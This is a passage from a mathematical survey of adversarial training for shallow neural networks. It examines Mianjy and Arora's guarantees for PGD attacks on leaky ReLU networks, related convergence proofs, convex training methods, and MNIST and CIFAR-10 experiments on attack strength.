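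Scaling up W pushes z* below this threshold but costs more steps, so there is a best scale. Let K = νκ√m‖W‖, the most that the score can change over a distance ν. With the largest allowed step size, the last term is K²/T. The weakest attack that the theorem covers has z* = −2(1 − α)K, and PGD is then certain to flip the label once T exceeds

K² / [log 2 − 2 log(1 + e^(−(1−α)K))]

provided the bracket is positive. This number is smallest when K is about 1.45/(1 − α), where it is about 7.7/(1 − α)². That is 124 steps at α = 0.75 and 774 at α = 0.9. In the earlier example with α = 0.8, multiplying the hidden weights by 5 instead of 10 cuts the guaranteed number of steps from 336 to 173. Steps of fixed length are still better, with a limit of 1/(1 − α)² at any scale.

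### What the condition on β excludes

The condition is easier to judge as a distance. When W has unit norm, the score changes by at most κ√m per unit distance. If the score at x* is −β, the network therefore misclassifies every point closer to x* than β/(κ√m). For the smallest β the theorem allows, this distance is 2(1 − α)ν. So the theorem covers an attack only if x* is the centre of a misclassified ball of that radius.

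Since x* is at most ν away from x, the ball comes within ν − 2(1 − α)ν = (2α − 1)ν of x. An input with a β-effective attack at radius ν can therefore already be flipped at radius (2α − 1)ν.

| Slope α | Radius of the misclassified ball around x* | Radius at which the label already flips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | ν |
| 0.9 | 0.2ν | 0.8ν |
| 0.75 | 0.5ν | 0.5ν |
| 0.5 | ν | 0 |

The β-robust error at radius ν is never larger than the ordinary robust error at radius (2α − 1)ν. At α = 0.5, it is never larger than the clean error, so any bound on the clean error also bounds the β-robust error, without an attack.

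The reverse does not hold, because a small β-robust error does not even imply a small clean error. One counterexample has α = 0.75, ν = 0.2 and two units with output weights +1/√2 and −1/√2 and hidden weights (0.7, 0) and (0.714, 0). W has norm 1, and the output at (p, q) is about −0.01p for positive p and −0.0075p for negative p. Every input has p = 1 or p = −1, and its label is the sign of p. The network gets every input wrong, but the lowest score within the radius is −0.012. The theorem needs β = 0.1, and −0.012 is above −0.1, so the β-robust error is zero.

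### Slopes in common use

The usual leaky ReLU slopes are all below 0.5. The default is 0.01 in PyTorch's *LeakyReLU* and PaddlePaddle's *LeakyReLU*, and 0.3 in Keras' *LeakyReLU layer*. Keras also offers leaky ReLU as a plain function, with a default of 0.2 according to R Documentation's *Leaky relu activation function*.

At such slopes, x lies well inside the misclassified ball around x*, so the network must misclassify every point within (1 − 2α)ν of x. That distance is 0.4ν at a slope of 0.3 and 0.98ν at a slope of 0.01. For ordinary ReLU, the ball has radius 2ν and contains every allowed point, so an input counts only if no allowed perturbation would correct it. Mianjy and Arora use ordinary ReLU in their experiments on MNIST zeros and ones.

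These figures limit what the theorem certifies. The network itself may be far more robust, and PGD may work perfectly on it. Suppose half the units have output weight +κ and hidden weights u/√m, where u is a unit vector, and the other half have −κ and −u/√m. The output is then κ√m(1 + α)/2 times u·x. This is linear in x for every α, so PGD finds the exact worst perturbation. But an input has a β-effective attack only if its distance to the decision boundary is at most

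ν[1 − 4(1 − α)/(1 + α)]

This is 0.43ν at α = 0.75 and zero at α = 0.6. PGD flips this network's prediction on every vulnerable input, but at α = 0.6 the theorem covers none of the vulnerable inputs that the network classifies correctly.

### A lower threshold

Part of the loss comes from slack in the proof. Hidden units that switch between the current point x_t and x* can raise s_t, the score that x* would have with the slopes at x_t, by at most (1 − α)νκ√m‖W‖. Mianjy and Arora require twice this bound, although any amount above the bound would suffice.

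Suppose β = (1 − α + δ)νκ√m for some small positive δ. As long as x_t is within ν of x*, s_t is at most −δνκ√m‖W‖. The earlier argument for fixed-length steps then applies with step length δν, so the attack flips the label within 1/δ² steps. Setting δ = 1 − α recovers the original threshold and step count.

The signs of the output weights allow a further saving. Leaky ReLU is convex, so its graph never lies below the line that continues its slope at x_t through the origin. For a unit whose output weight has the same sign as the label, using the slope at x_t can therefore only lower s_t. Only units with the opposite sign can raise it. If half the units have each sign, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives √(m/2) in place of √m, and the threshold becomes

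β = [(1 − α)/√2 + δ]νκ√m

An input that meets this condition can already be flipped at radius [1 − (1 − α)/√2 − δ]ν. With δ = 0.1, which requires at most 100 steps, the radius is 0.72ν at α = 0.75, 0.55ν at α = 0.5 and 0.19ν for ordinary ReLU. With this δ, the guarantee can cover some correctly classified inputs even for ReLU.

### Where PGD fails

For an attack that starts at x, the threshold cannot be much lower. In one example, two units have output weights −κ and +κ and hidden weights (1, −s) and (α, s), with s small and positive. The input x = (0, c) has label +1, with c slightly larger than ν. Near the vertical line through x, the first unit is off and the second is on. Their horizontal effects cancel, which leaves a score of κ(1 + α)sq at (p, q). PGD moves straight down and gets stuck at the bottom of the disc, where the score is still positive.

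Further to the right, the first unit switches on, and the score drops by about κ(1 − α) per unit of distance. As s shrinks towards zero, the best attack approaches

β = (1 − α)νκ√m / √(2(1 + α²))

At α = 0.5 this is 0.32νκ√m. PGD can fail on attacks of nearly that strength, while the lower threshold guarantees success above 0.35νκ√m and Mianjy and Arora's condition requires νκ√m. For ordinary ReLU, the thresholds for failure and guaranteed success are both 0.71νκ√m. PGD from a fixed start therefore needs some condition of this kind, although a random start in the right half of the disc would avoid the failure here.

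Exact computations suggest that something similar happens on trained networks. The condition excludes all inputs whose nearest flip lies close to the edge of the ball, and PGD tends to miss the flips for these inputs. Tjeng and colleagues found this pattern in all four convolutional MNIST networks they compared. When the nearest flip was at a given distance well inside the radius, PGD also did worse on networks trained to resist larger perturbations.

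### Shrinking the output weights

Mianjy and Arora say that robustness is possible "with arbitrarily small β". In a corollary, they set κ = β/(2ν(1 − α)√m), so any desired β meets the condition if the output weights are small enough. But a smaller κ shrinks every score by the same factor.

Suppose α = 0.75, ν = 0.1 and m = 100. At κ = 0.1 the condition requires β = 0.05, and a perturbed input with a score of −0.03 (with W at unit norm) falls short of it. Reducing κ to 0.001 lowers the required β to 0.0005, but the score becomes −0.0003 and still falls short. The misclassified ball around x* still needs a radius of 2(1 − α)ν because κ cancels out of β/(κ√m), so the corollary excludes exactly the same attacks as the theorem.

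The new κ doesn't change the kind of training either. Dividing κ by 100 and multiplying the initial W by 100 gives the same initial network. If the training step size is also 10,000 times larger, as the corollary permits, the network is the same at every later step too. If the initial W is unchanged, training just starts from a network with smaller outputs.

A misprint hides how little the corollary changes. The printed number of attack steps grows like 1/β², as if a small β were a harder target. Substituting the new κ into the condition of their theorem on the whole training run gives instead

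T ≥ 2β²‖W‖² / ((1 − α)²ε)

where ε is the target error. This depends on β only through the product β‖W‖, which stays the same when κ shrinks and W grows to compensate. The smaller β therefore costs nothing extra, and it buys no extra robustness.

### Setting β to zero

At β = 0, the β-robust error becomes the ordinary robust error. Mianjy and Arora cover this case only for α = 1, where the network is linear. For other slopes, they note that PGD may need unlimited time when the best attack barely flips the label.

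Running PGD for longer does not help in the network where it gets stuck, even though the best attack there lowers the score well below zero. A different attack could succeed on that network, but the hardness results imply that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time attack finds every flip on every leaky ReLU network.

The threshold β would be unnecessary if the inner loop were exact. Mianjy and Arora's lemma for the outer loop holds for any attack that stays within the radius, so with an exact attack it would bound the robust error directly. Wang, Zhang and Arora (2024) take this approach in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*. They bound the ordinary robust error for ReLU and leaky ReLU networks without a threshold (their β is the rate of wrong labels in the data), but they assume that the inner loop returns the exact maximiser. Their experiments use 20 steps of PGD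 instead. They criticise Mianjy and Arora's result for its restrictive assumption about the data and do not discuss its threshold.

Because an exact attack may be computationally infeasible, Zhang, Wang and Arora assume in *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Training for Shallow Neural Networks* that the attack's loss is within some β₁ of the maximum. Their bound on the robust loss under stochastic training rises by β₁. They say that more computation can reduce β₁ and include PGD among the attacks this assumption covers, but they do not prove that PGD reaches any given β₁. A local maximum can prevent PGD from reaching it. In the original two-unit example, PGD from x stops with a logistic loss of 0.68 when the maximum is 0.79, so β₁ stays at about 0.10 however long the attack runs.

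That example uses leaky ReLU, but Zhang and colleagues' theorems require a smooth activation. For smooth networks, the contraction argument does make β₁ as small as desired if the radius stays below g/(2L) for every training input throughout training.

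## Proofs for the whole training run

Mianjy and Arora prove that training on good perturbations produces a robust network when a hyperplane separates the two classes with a large enough margin. The part of their proof about the weights holds for any attack, and the attack's strength affects only how much robustness the result implies.

### The theorem

Training takes one new example (x, y) at a time. PGD perturbs x to x′, and a gradient step on the ordinary logistic loss at x′ updates the hidden weights W. Mianjy and Arora assume that every input has length at most R, and that some unit vector v* satisfies

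y v*·x ≥ γ

for every example. Every input then lies at least γ from the hyperplane v*·x = 0, on the side that matches its label. They also require γ > ν, so no allowed perturbation reaches the hyperplane. This is a realizable setting, because the linear classifier v* has a robust error of zero.

For a target error ε and initial weights close to zero, the theorem guarantees that one of the first

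T = 64(R + ν)² / [α²(γ − ν)²ε²]

networks has an expected β-robust error of at most 2ε. The threshold β must be at least 2ν(1 − α)κ√m, as in the theorem on PGD. The training step size η can be at most 1/[κ²m(R + ν)²], and each attack must run for at least 8ν²/(η_atk ε) steps, where η_atk is the attack's own step size. The network can have any width, and larger initial weights only increase T.

### The perceptron argument

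The proof adapts the classic analysis of the perceptron, an early algorithm for training linear classifiers. It compares W with a fixed network V*, whose row r is v*/√m if the output weight a_r is positive and −v*/√m if it is negative. V* has norm 1 and classifies every perturbed input correctly. Write z_t for the signed score at the perturbed input in step t, and P_t = 1/(1 + e^z_t) for the wrong-class probability there. The update is

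W_{t+1} = W_t + ηP_t y∇_W f(x′_t)

First consider the alignment between W and V*, the sum of the products of their matching entries. A perturbation of length ν lowers y v*·x by at most ν, so y v*·x′ is still at least γ − ν. Every unit has a slope of at least α, and the signs in V* make all m units contribute in the same direction. Each update therefore raises the alignment by at least

ηP_t κ√m α(γ − ν)

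The norm of W grows more slowly. Multiplying the gradient in W by W gives back the output, as it does for the input, so expanding the square gives

‖W_{t+1}‖² = ‖W_t‖² + 2ηP_t z_t + η²P_t²‖∇_W f(x′_t)‖²

The product P_t z_t is always below 1, and the limit on η keeps the last term to at most η, so the squared norm grows by at most 3η per step. The norm starts near zero, so after T steps it is at most about √(3ηT).

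The alignment cannot exceed the norm of W, because V* has norm 1. This gives

ηκ√m α(γ − ν)(P₁ + … + P_T) ≤ √(3ηT)

If the wrong-class probabilities stayed above some fixed level, the left side would grow in proportion to T and eventually overtake the right side. With the largest allowed step size,

average of P_t ≤ √3(R + ν) / [α(γ − ν)√T]

Each example is new when it arrives, so P_t is an unbiased estimate of the average wrong-class probability of network W_t on new inputs under the same attack. At least one of the T networks must do at least as well as their average.

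The theorem then follows from the guarantee for PGD. If an input has a β-effective attack, the wrong-class probability at that attack is at least 1/2, and at most twice the probability PGD finds, plus an error term. The share of such inputs is therefore at most four times the average of P_t, plus twice the error term. With the stated numbers of training and attack steps, each of these two terms is at most ε.

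The proof requires α > 0. A ReLU unit that is off at x′ receives no update, so the alignment may not grow if most units are off. With leaky ReLU, every unit gets updated on every example, although slowly when α is small.

### Any attack inside the ball

The argument about the weights uses only the facts that x′ has length at most R + ν and that y v*·x′ is at least γ − ν. Both bounds hold at every point of the ball, so, as Mianjy and Arora point out, their lemma covers any attack that stays within the radius. Such attacks include PGD stopped after one step, random noise, and an attack that leaves x unchanged.

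If the attack leaves every input unchanged, the lemma bounds only the clean error. With an exact attack, every vulnerable input has P_t of at least 1/2, so the full robust error is at most twice the average of P_t, and no threshold β is needed.

### A worked example

Take R = 1, γ = 0.3, ν = 0.1, α = 0.75 and ε = 0.05, with κ = 1/√m and small initial weights. Then

T = 64 × 1.21 / (0.5625 × 0.04 × 0.0025)

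which is about 1.4 million training examples. They guarantee a β-robust error of at most 10%, with β = 0.05. An exact attack would need only about 86,000 examples, and would guarantee a full robust error of at most 10%.

The number of examples grows quickly as the radius approaches the margin. It is about 0.5 million at ν = 0, 6.6 million at ν = 0.2 and 760 million at ν = 0.29.

The attack steps take far more computation. In this example each attack needs 1.6‖W‖² steps, and the proof only limits ‖W‖² to about 3.4 million by the end of training. In the worst case, the attack on the last example takes over 5 million steps, and all the attacks together take about 3.8 trillion. Halving ε multiplies this total by 32.

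Weights probably grow much more slowly than this in practice. On linear models with an exact max-norm attack, Feng and Paudice prove that the norm grows roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps. If the weights in the example grew at the rate of Feng and Paudice's lower bound, the norm would end near 50, and the last attack would take about 4,000 steps. The proof is also loose because it bounds the growth of the squared norm by 3η per step, when the growth is actually at most about 0.61η. Using the smaller bound cuts the number of examples by a factor of more than six.

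The guarantee applies to some network produced during training, not necessarily the final one. It bounds the error averaged over the random training examples, so an unlucky run can do worse. The proof bounds the average error over all T networks, so choosing one of them at random gives the same bound on expected error. If the expected error is 10%, then by Markov's inequality the chosen network's error is below 20% at least half the time.

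### How hard is this problem?

Mianjy and Arora acknowledge that data like these do not require a nonlinear network. Here a perceptron trained with the exact linear attack would do much better. If it updates only when the worst perturbation makes it misclassify x, the same comparison of alignment with norm limits it to (R + ν)²/(γ − ν)² mistakes, or 30 in the example. Over 300 examples, its average robust error is therefore at most 10% in expectation.

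The network can also learn with far fewer examples if training skips the examples that the attack fails to flip. Each update then happens at a point with a negative score, so the norm grows even more slowly. Starting near zero, the network makes at most

(R + ν)² / [α²(γ − ν)²]

mistakes, which is 53 in the example. This holds for any attack inside the ball. PGD with steps of fixed length flips every input that has a β-effective attack within 1/(1 − α)² = 16 steps, so 530 examples suffice for an expected β-robust error of 10%. The whole run takes at most about 8,500 attack steps.

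Mianjy and Arora do not analyse this version, but it uses the same assumptions and β. Their step counts are large mainly because they prove guarantees for the logistic loss and raw gradient steps.

### Very wide networks

Older proofs assume that the network is extremely wide instead of assuming that the data are linearly separable. *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues, 2020) and *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Gao and colleagues, 2019) treat training as a repeated game. In round t, the attack perturbs the training inputs, which fixes a loss L_t as a function of the weights. The network incurs the loss L_t(W_t) and then takes a gradient step.

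If each L_t were convex in the weights, we could follow the squared distance from W_t to any fixed W*, much as the proof for PGD follows the distance from x_t to x*. For small enough steps and enough rounds, the result would be

average of L_t(W_t) ≤ average of L_t(W*) + ε

The attack computes its perturbations to raise the loss of W_t, not W*. L_t(W*) still cannot exceed the robust loss of W*, because the robust loss uses the worst perturbation of each input. The training loss under the attack is therefore at most slightly higher than the robust loss of W*.

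A real network's loss is not convex in its weights, but under lazy training, the weights of a very wide network stay near their initial values. The output is then almost linear in the weights, so the convex argument holds approximately. The proof must still show that a robust W* exists this close to the initial weights.

Gao and colleagues prove this with a general result about approximating functions, which makes the required width exponential in the input dimension d. Zhang and colleagues construct a robust function directly from the n training examples:

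f*(x) = y₁q(x₁·x) + … + y_n q(x_n·x)

All inputs have length 1, and q is a polynomial that is close to 1 when its argument is near 1 and close to 0 otherwise. Let D be the smallest distance between two training inputs. The dot product with x_i is at least 1 − ν²/2 for a perturbed version of x_i, and at most 1 − (D − ν)²/2 for a perturbed version of any other training input. q has to fall from near 1 to near 0 in the gap between these values, which has width D(D − 2ν)/2. A narrower gap requires a polynomial of higher degree and a wider network to represent it.

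The resulting width is polynomial in d and in (n/ε) raised to the power 1/[D(D − 2ν)]. For random inputs, Zhang and colleagues put D at about 1.22 and take 0.05 as the largest usual radius ν, which makes the exponent about 0.73. If the closest pair of inputs were only 0.5 apart, the exponent would be 5. With 50,000 images and ε = 0.1, (n/ε)⁵ is about 3 × 10²⁸.

| Work | Network | Width | Assumption on the data | What training makes small |
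|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mianjy and Arora | One hidden layer, leaky ReLU | Any | A hyperplane separates the classes with margin above ν | β-robust error on new inputs |
| *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, deep networks | ReLU, with weights projected back towards the start | Polynomial in d and 1/ε | Allowed sets of differently labelled inputs do not touch | Training loss under the attack in use, compared with the best robust loss nearby |
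| The same paper, shallow networks | One hidden layer, smooth activation | Exponential in d | The same | Training loss under the attack in use |
| Zhang and colleagues | One hidden layer, ReLU | A power of n/ε that depends on D | Training inputs more than 2ν apart | Training loss under the attack in use |

Even the polynomial bound for deep networks is large. It grows like 1/ε⁷, so ε = 0.1 gives a factor of 10 million.

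Zhang and colleagues assume much less about the labels than Mianjy and Arora do. They allow even random labels, as long as the balls around the training inputs do not touch. But a network can memorise random labels, so their theorem gives no guarantee for new inputs.

Wang and colleagues' proof that lazily trained networks stay vulnerable does not contradict this existence result. In their setting, the random starting network has a large input gradient that training barely changes. Zhang and colleagues use smaller initial weights, ±1/m^(1/3) at the output and a variance of 1/m in the hidden layer, so the starting network's gradient shrinks towards zero as the width m grows and no longer outweighs what the network learns.

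Both older proofs accept any attack, as Mianjy and Arora's lemma does, so neither shows that PGD finds good perturbations.

### Training without PGD

Convex training avoids the two loops by rewriting the whole problem as one convex program, which standard solvers can solve to the global optimum. In a ReLU network, a hidden unit can split the n training inputs into "on" and "off" in only finitely many ways. Once we fix a unit's on-off pattern, its output on the training inputs is linear in its weights. The convex program includes two weight vectors for every possible pattern, one for each sign of the output weight, and requires each vector to produce its pattern. Pilanci and Ergen showed in 2020 that, for ordinary training with a penalty on large weights, solving this program also gives the best solution of the original problem if the network is wide enough, and that the required width is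 at most n + 1 hidden units.

Bai, Gautam and colleagues (2022) extend this to perturbed inputs in *Practical Convex Formulations of One-hidden-layer Neural Network Adversarial Training*. They require each unit to stay either on or off throughout the allowed set around each training input. The network is then linear within each set, so the worst perturbation has the same closed form as for a linear classifier. In the max norm, a unit with weights v keeps its state around an input x exactly when |x·v| is at least ν times the sum of the absolute values of v's entries.

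This restriction excludes many networks, possibly including the most robust ones, so the program gives only an upper bound on the best achievable robust loss. In the Euclidean version, the restriction would exclude the original two-unit network at radius 0.9, because each unit's hyperplane passes within 0.71 of x. The method makes the inner loop exact by ruling out the switching units that can make PGD fail.

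The number of patterns grows exponentially with the rank of the data, so Bai and colleagues use a random sample of them. They prove that the sample only needs to grow linearly with n, the number of training inputs. With 1,000 inputs, for example, about 100,000 patterns are enough to give at least a 90% chance that one more random pattern would have at most a 10% chance of lowering the loss. The theorem does not limit how much a rare pattern missing from the sample could have lowered the loss.

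Kuelbs, Lall and Pilanci (2024), in *Adversarial Training of Polynomial and ReLU Activation Networks via Convex Optimization*, obtain an exact reformulation by changing the activation to

σ(z) = 0.09z² + 0.5z + 0.47

which roughly follows ReLU near zero. The network's output is then a quadratic function of the input. Minimising a quadratic over a Euclidean ball is tractable even when the quadratic is not convex, and a semidefinite program can include the exact worst case as a constraint. If the network has enough units, and 2(d + 1) always suffice, the program finds the best possible value of the penalised robust training loss.

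The drawback is a much less expressive network, because a quadratic classifier stays quadratic however many units it has. The exactness also depends on the Euclidean norm. In the max norm, Awasthi and colleagues could only approximate the worst perturbation for a quadratic classifier. Kuelbs and colleagues nevertheless test their networks with max-norm attacks. On a breast cancer dataset, at an attack size of 0.9, their network is 76% accurate, compared with 15% for the one without adversarial training. These figures come from the one-step attack FGSM, so a stronger attack could lower both.

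A third approach replaces the attack with a bound on how fast the network's output can change with its input. In *Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks*, Yin and Lesage-Landry (2026) add such a bound to the training loss as a penalty. They start from a trained ReLU network and fix its output weights, its on-off patterns and some auxiliary variables in the bound, which makes the remaining problem convex. The original network is one of the candidates, so the solution's objective value is at least as good as the original's. Convex programs with randomly sampled patterns lack this guarantee and can do worse than ordinary gradient training.

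The improvement is in the sum of the fitting error and the penalty, so the new network could fit better without being more robust. Yin and Lesage-Landry report gains in both accuracy and robustness to PGD, but only on some of their regression datasets.

### When an exact attack misleads the update

In the two-unit network, a weight update at an exact worst perturbation increased the worst-case loss. In *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, Latorre and colleagues (2023) use a counterexample to refute an earlier argument that this cannot happen. Mądry and colleagues had made that argument in an appendix, where they used Danskin's theorem to conclude that a small step against the loss gradient at any worst perturbation reduces the worst-case loss, provided the gradient is not zero.

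By Danskin's theorem, moving the weights in a given direction changes the robust loss at the largest of the rates found at the individual worst perturbations. If there is only one worst perturbation, stepping against the gradient of the loss there lowers the robust loss. If there are several, a step that lowers the loss at one may raise it at another, and the robust loss then rises too. *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* emphasises that a smaller learning rate does not help in that case, because the step is not in a descent direction.

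In the two-unit network, averaging the gradients at the two worst points solves the problem. A step of 0.1 times this average raises the worst score in the disc from −0.179 to −0.161.

Latorre and colleagues' method, Danskin's Descent Direction, generalises this. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* describes the method as collecting a finite set of adversarial examples and searching for the weighted average of their gradients that best approximates the steepest descent direction. The method can still miss a maximiser that the attack never found. On the CIFAR-10 images, Latorre and colleagues report that robustness rose faster early in training and that training was more stable than with PGD. But PGD training did better on networks that combine ReLU with batch normalisation (a common rescaling of the values inside a network), which they say current theory cannot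 explain.

The perceptron argument and the repeated-game proofs do not require a unique worst perturbation, because they do not rely on the robust loss falling at every step. In the perceptron argument, an update may make the network temporarily less robust, but it still moves W towards V*.

### Exact attacks with large steps

For linear classifiers, Feng and Paudice show that training can behave badly even when the attack is exact and the worst perturbation is almost always unique. They study gradient descent on the full training set under max-norm perturbations, with any constant step size. If a linear classifier can separate all the perturbed inputs, the weights converge in direction to the classifier with the largest robust margin, and on any fixed dataset the loss falls to zero at a rate of about 1/T after T steps.

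But no such rate holds uniformly across datasets. For any radius ν below 2 and any sufficiently large number of steps T, one can construct a dataset on which the loss after T steps is still above a constant that depends only on ν. This holds for every constant step size. If training on that dataset continues forever, the loss rises infinitely often.

A smaller example of the same kind shows how the loss can rise. Take one input, x = (2, 0.1, 0.1), with label +1, radius 1 and step size 1, and start from zero weights. The attack can reverse the sign of the second and third coordinates, so their ideal weight is zero. The first step sets these two weights to 0.05, and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.34. The second step overshoots zero to −0.21, and the loss rises to 0.36. It rises again on the seventh step, from 0.119 to 0.124. The two weights keep jumping across zero, where the robust loss has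 a kink, and the jumps shrink only as fast as the loss does.

With many such coordinates, the jumps can outweigh all progress on the first one. Feng and Paudice use 16T⁴ of them, and their theorem requires T > 32, so the smallest inputs it covers have more than 16 million coordinates, compared with 784 for an MNIST image. The theorem rules out a convergence rate that does not depend on dimension, but it does not show that training on ordinary images stalls.

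This is consistent with the perceptron argument, where the bound on the number of steps grows with the square of the maximum length of the perturbed inputs. In the max norm, that length can reach R + ν√d, so the bound is far above T on Feng and Paudice's dataset. The Euclidean penalty ν‖w‖ has a kink only where all the weights are zero, and Feng and Paudice say that their negative result does not extend to other norms.

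By contrast, when logistic regression is trained on separable data without an attack, the loss eventually falls at every step, whatever the constant step size, according to a 2024 result by Wu and colleagues. A suitably large step size also speeds up convergence over T steps from about 1/T to about 1/T².

Euclidean attacks cause a related problem in regression. Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, studies linear least squares on a stream of new examples, solving the attack exactly at each step. No constant learning rate guarantees that the weights move steadily towards the best robust solution, although some do when there is no attack and no noise in the targets. A plausible reason is that the worst-case error on an example, |residual| + ν‖w‖, stays positive even when the residual is zero, so individual examples keep changing the weights.

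For neural networks, the evidence on large steps is mostly experimental. Feng and Paudice trained four kinds of network on CIFAR-10 and tracked the sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss in the weights. In ordinary training, sharpness usually rises to about 2/η and hovers there. In adversarial training, it rises and then oscillates with a downward trend. Random perturbations did not produce this decline, so changing the inputs at every step is not enough to cause it. Low sharpness should make an update more likely to reduce the loss at the current perturbed inputs. But Feng and Paudice compute sharpness with those inputs held fixed, so it does not measure what happens when the attack moves to a different maximiser.

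### Why train on perturbed inputs at all?

Ordinary gradient descent can also approach the most robust classifier, but sometimes extremely slowly. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026) analyses a network with two ReLU units and two training points, −1 and +1 on a line. The best decision threshold is 0, which makes the network robust to every perturbation smaller than 1. Once the network classifies both points correctly, gradient descent moves the threshold towards 0, but for almost all initial weights the distance left after t steps shrinks only like 1/ln t.

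If that distance were exactly 1/ln t, the network would be robust at radius 0.9 after about 22,000 steps, but at radius 0.99 only after about 10⁴³. Progress is slow because the network already classifies both points correctly with growing confidence, so their gradients shrink. Adversarial training with an exact attack avoids this cause of delay. As long as a perturbation can move a point across the threshold, the attack finds a misclassified point, where the logistic loss has at least half its maximum slope.

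## Experiments on attack strength in training and testing

In experiments, an imperfect inner attack is often enough to make a network robust. But training loses much of its benefit when the attack's steps are too short to reach the edge of the allowed set, and it can collapse when the attack takes only one step. Testing needs a stronger attack than training, because an input is wrongly counted as robust when the attack misses a perturbation that would change the network's prediction.

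### The reflected loss on handwritten zeros and ones

Mianjy and Arora tested the reflected loss on MNIST zeros and ones, with 12,665 training images and 2,115 test images. Their network had one hidden layer of 100 ReLU units. They trained it either without an attack or with one of several versions of PGD, then attacked each trained network with both losses. The attack radius was 0.1 in the max norm and 2 in the Euclidean norm. The table gives the error in per cent, averaged over 10 runs. BIM, the basic iterative method, repeats FGSM's sign step several times.

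| Attack used in training | FGSM, either loss | BIM, either loss | Max-norm PGD, ordinary loss | Max-norm PGD, reflected loss | Euclidean PGD, ordinary loss | Euclidean PGD, reflected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6 | 28.6 | 3.3 | 28.6 | 0.3 | 25.6 |
| Max-norm PGD, ordinary loss | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 5.0 |
| Max-norm PGD, reflected loss | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 4.2 |
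| Euclidean PGD, ordinary loss | 1.3 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 0.2 | 3.4 |
| Euclidean PGD, reflected loss | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 |

On the normally trained network, Euclidean PGD produced an error of 0.3% with the ordinary loss and 25.6% with the reflected loss. The attack with the ordinary loss hardly moved the images, because the gradient of that loss almost vanishes when the network classifies them confidently. At a signed score of 10, the loss gradient is only 0.000045 times the gradient of the score. The step size started at 10 and fell to a fifth of its value every 10 steps, so the step sizes sum to at most 125. As long as the score stays near 10, the attack can move an image by only about 0.006 times the length of the score's gradient, while the allowed radius is 2.

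FGSM and BIM give the same error with either loss because they use only the signs of the gradient's entries. Max-norm PGD gives 3.3% error with one loss and 28.6% with the other, so this version presumably takes raw gradient steps and then clips each pixel to the allowed range.

The experiment uses ordinary ReLU, so it tests neither of the paper's theorems. The theorem on the whole training run doesn't cover ordinary ReLU, and with that activation the theorem on PGD covers no correctly classified input. The experiment does support the practical point that the reflected loss makes raw-gradient attacks stronger.

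Mianjy and Arora also conclude that adversarial training does not need a strong attack. Training with the weak Euclidean attack lowered the error under the strong attack from 25.6% to 3.4%, but training with the strong attack lowered it to 0.8%, so the weak attack left about four times as many errors. The weak attack probably helped partly because scores are close to zero early in training, where the two losses have gradients of equal length.

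### How many attack steps training needs

Mianjy and Arora also trained a deep residual network on CIFAR-10 for 20 epochs (passes through the training images). They tested each network with 50 steps of PGD and 10 random restarts at radius 8/255 (8 of a pixel's 255 brightness levels). The table gives the robust accuracy in per cent after training with the ordinary loss, and the clean accuracy in brackets.

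| Training radius | 2 steps | 4 steps | 16 steps | 32 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 14.2 (91.3) | 20.7 (90.4) | 21.0 (90.1) | 20.8 (90.1) |
| 4/255 | 17.8 (90.7) | 30.3 (88.7) | 37.6 (86.7) | 37.3 (86.6) |
| 8/255 | 20.1 (90.5) | 34.2 (87.7) | 48.9 (78.4) | 48.9 (77.9) |
| 16/255 | 16.2 (85.9) | 21.5 (86.8) | 48.7 (68.4) | 45.3 (58.5) |

Switching to the reflected loss changed robust accuracy by at most 0.6 points. The number of attack steps used in training mattered far more. At radius 8/255, robust accuracy was 20% after training with two steps and 49% with 16, which contradicts the remark that strong attacks are unnecessary. Increasing the number of steps from 16 to 32 did not improve it further.

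However, more steps can help the attack both by letting it converge better and, if each step has a fixed length, by letting it travel further. Mianjy and Arora do not state the step size for these runs, only that they follow the set-up of *Revisiting and Advancing Fast Adversarial Training Through The Lens of Bi-Level Optimization* (2021).

Judging by the accuracies, the attacks appear to have used a short step of fixed length. At radius 2/255, four steps did as well as 32. At 8/255, four steps did much worse than 16, and at 16/255 clean accuracy was still falling between 16 and 32 steps. If the step had grown in proportion to the radius, the same number of steps would probably have been enough at every radius. Two steps at radius 8/255 gave about the same robust accuracy as a full attack at 2/255, which is consistent with a step of roughly 1/255. The two-step attack was probably weak mainly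 because it could not get far from the original image.

Other experiments support this reading. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, trained a similar network at radius 8/255. One step of 7/255 gave 45% robust accuracy with early stopping, and ten steps of 1.6/255 gave 50%. One long step was therefore much better than two short ones, although the two groups' training schedules differed.

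In *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019) varied the number of attack steps and the step size separately. With a step size of ν/6, training with 10 to 40 steps gave very similar robustness. They point out that 12 such steps in a constant direction can cross the whole allowed range, so further steps add little. With the number of steps fixed at 20, step sizes of ν/2 and ν/4 worked best, and ν/8 worked worst.

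### Measuring how far an attack has converged

To judge an attack during training, Wang and colleagues use a first-order stationary measure. Write ℓ for the loss as a function of the input. At a perturbed input x′, the measure is

c(x′) = max over allowed u of (u − x′)·∇ℓ(x′)

This is the largest further increase in the loss that the gradient at x′ predicts. It is never negative, and it is zero when the gradient predicts no improvement within the allowed set. In the max norm it equals

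ν‖∇ℓ(x′)‖₁ − (x′ − x)·∇ℓ(x′)

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values of the entries. For a Euclidean ball, the ordinary length replaces this sum.

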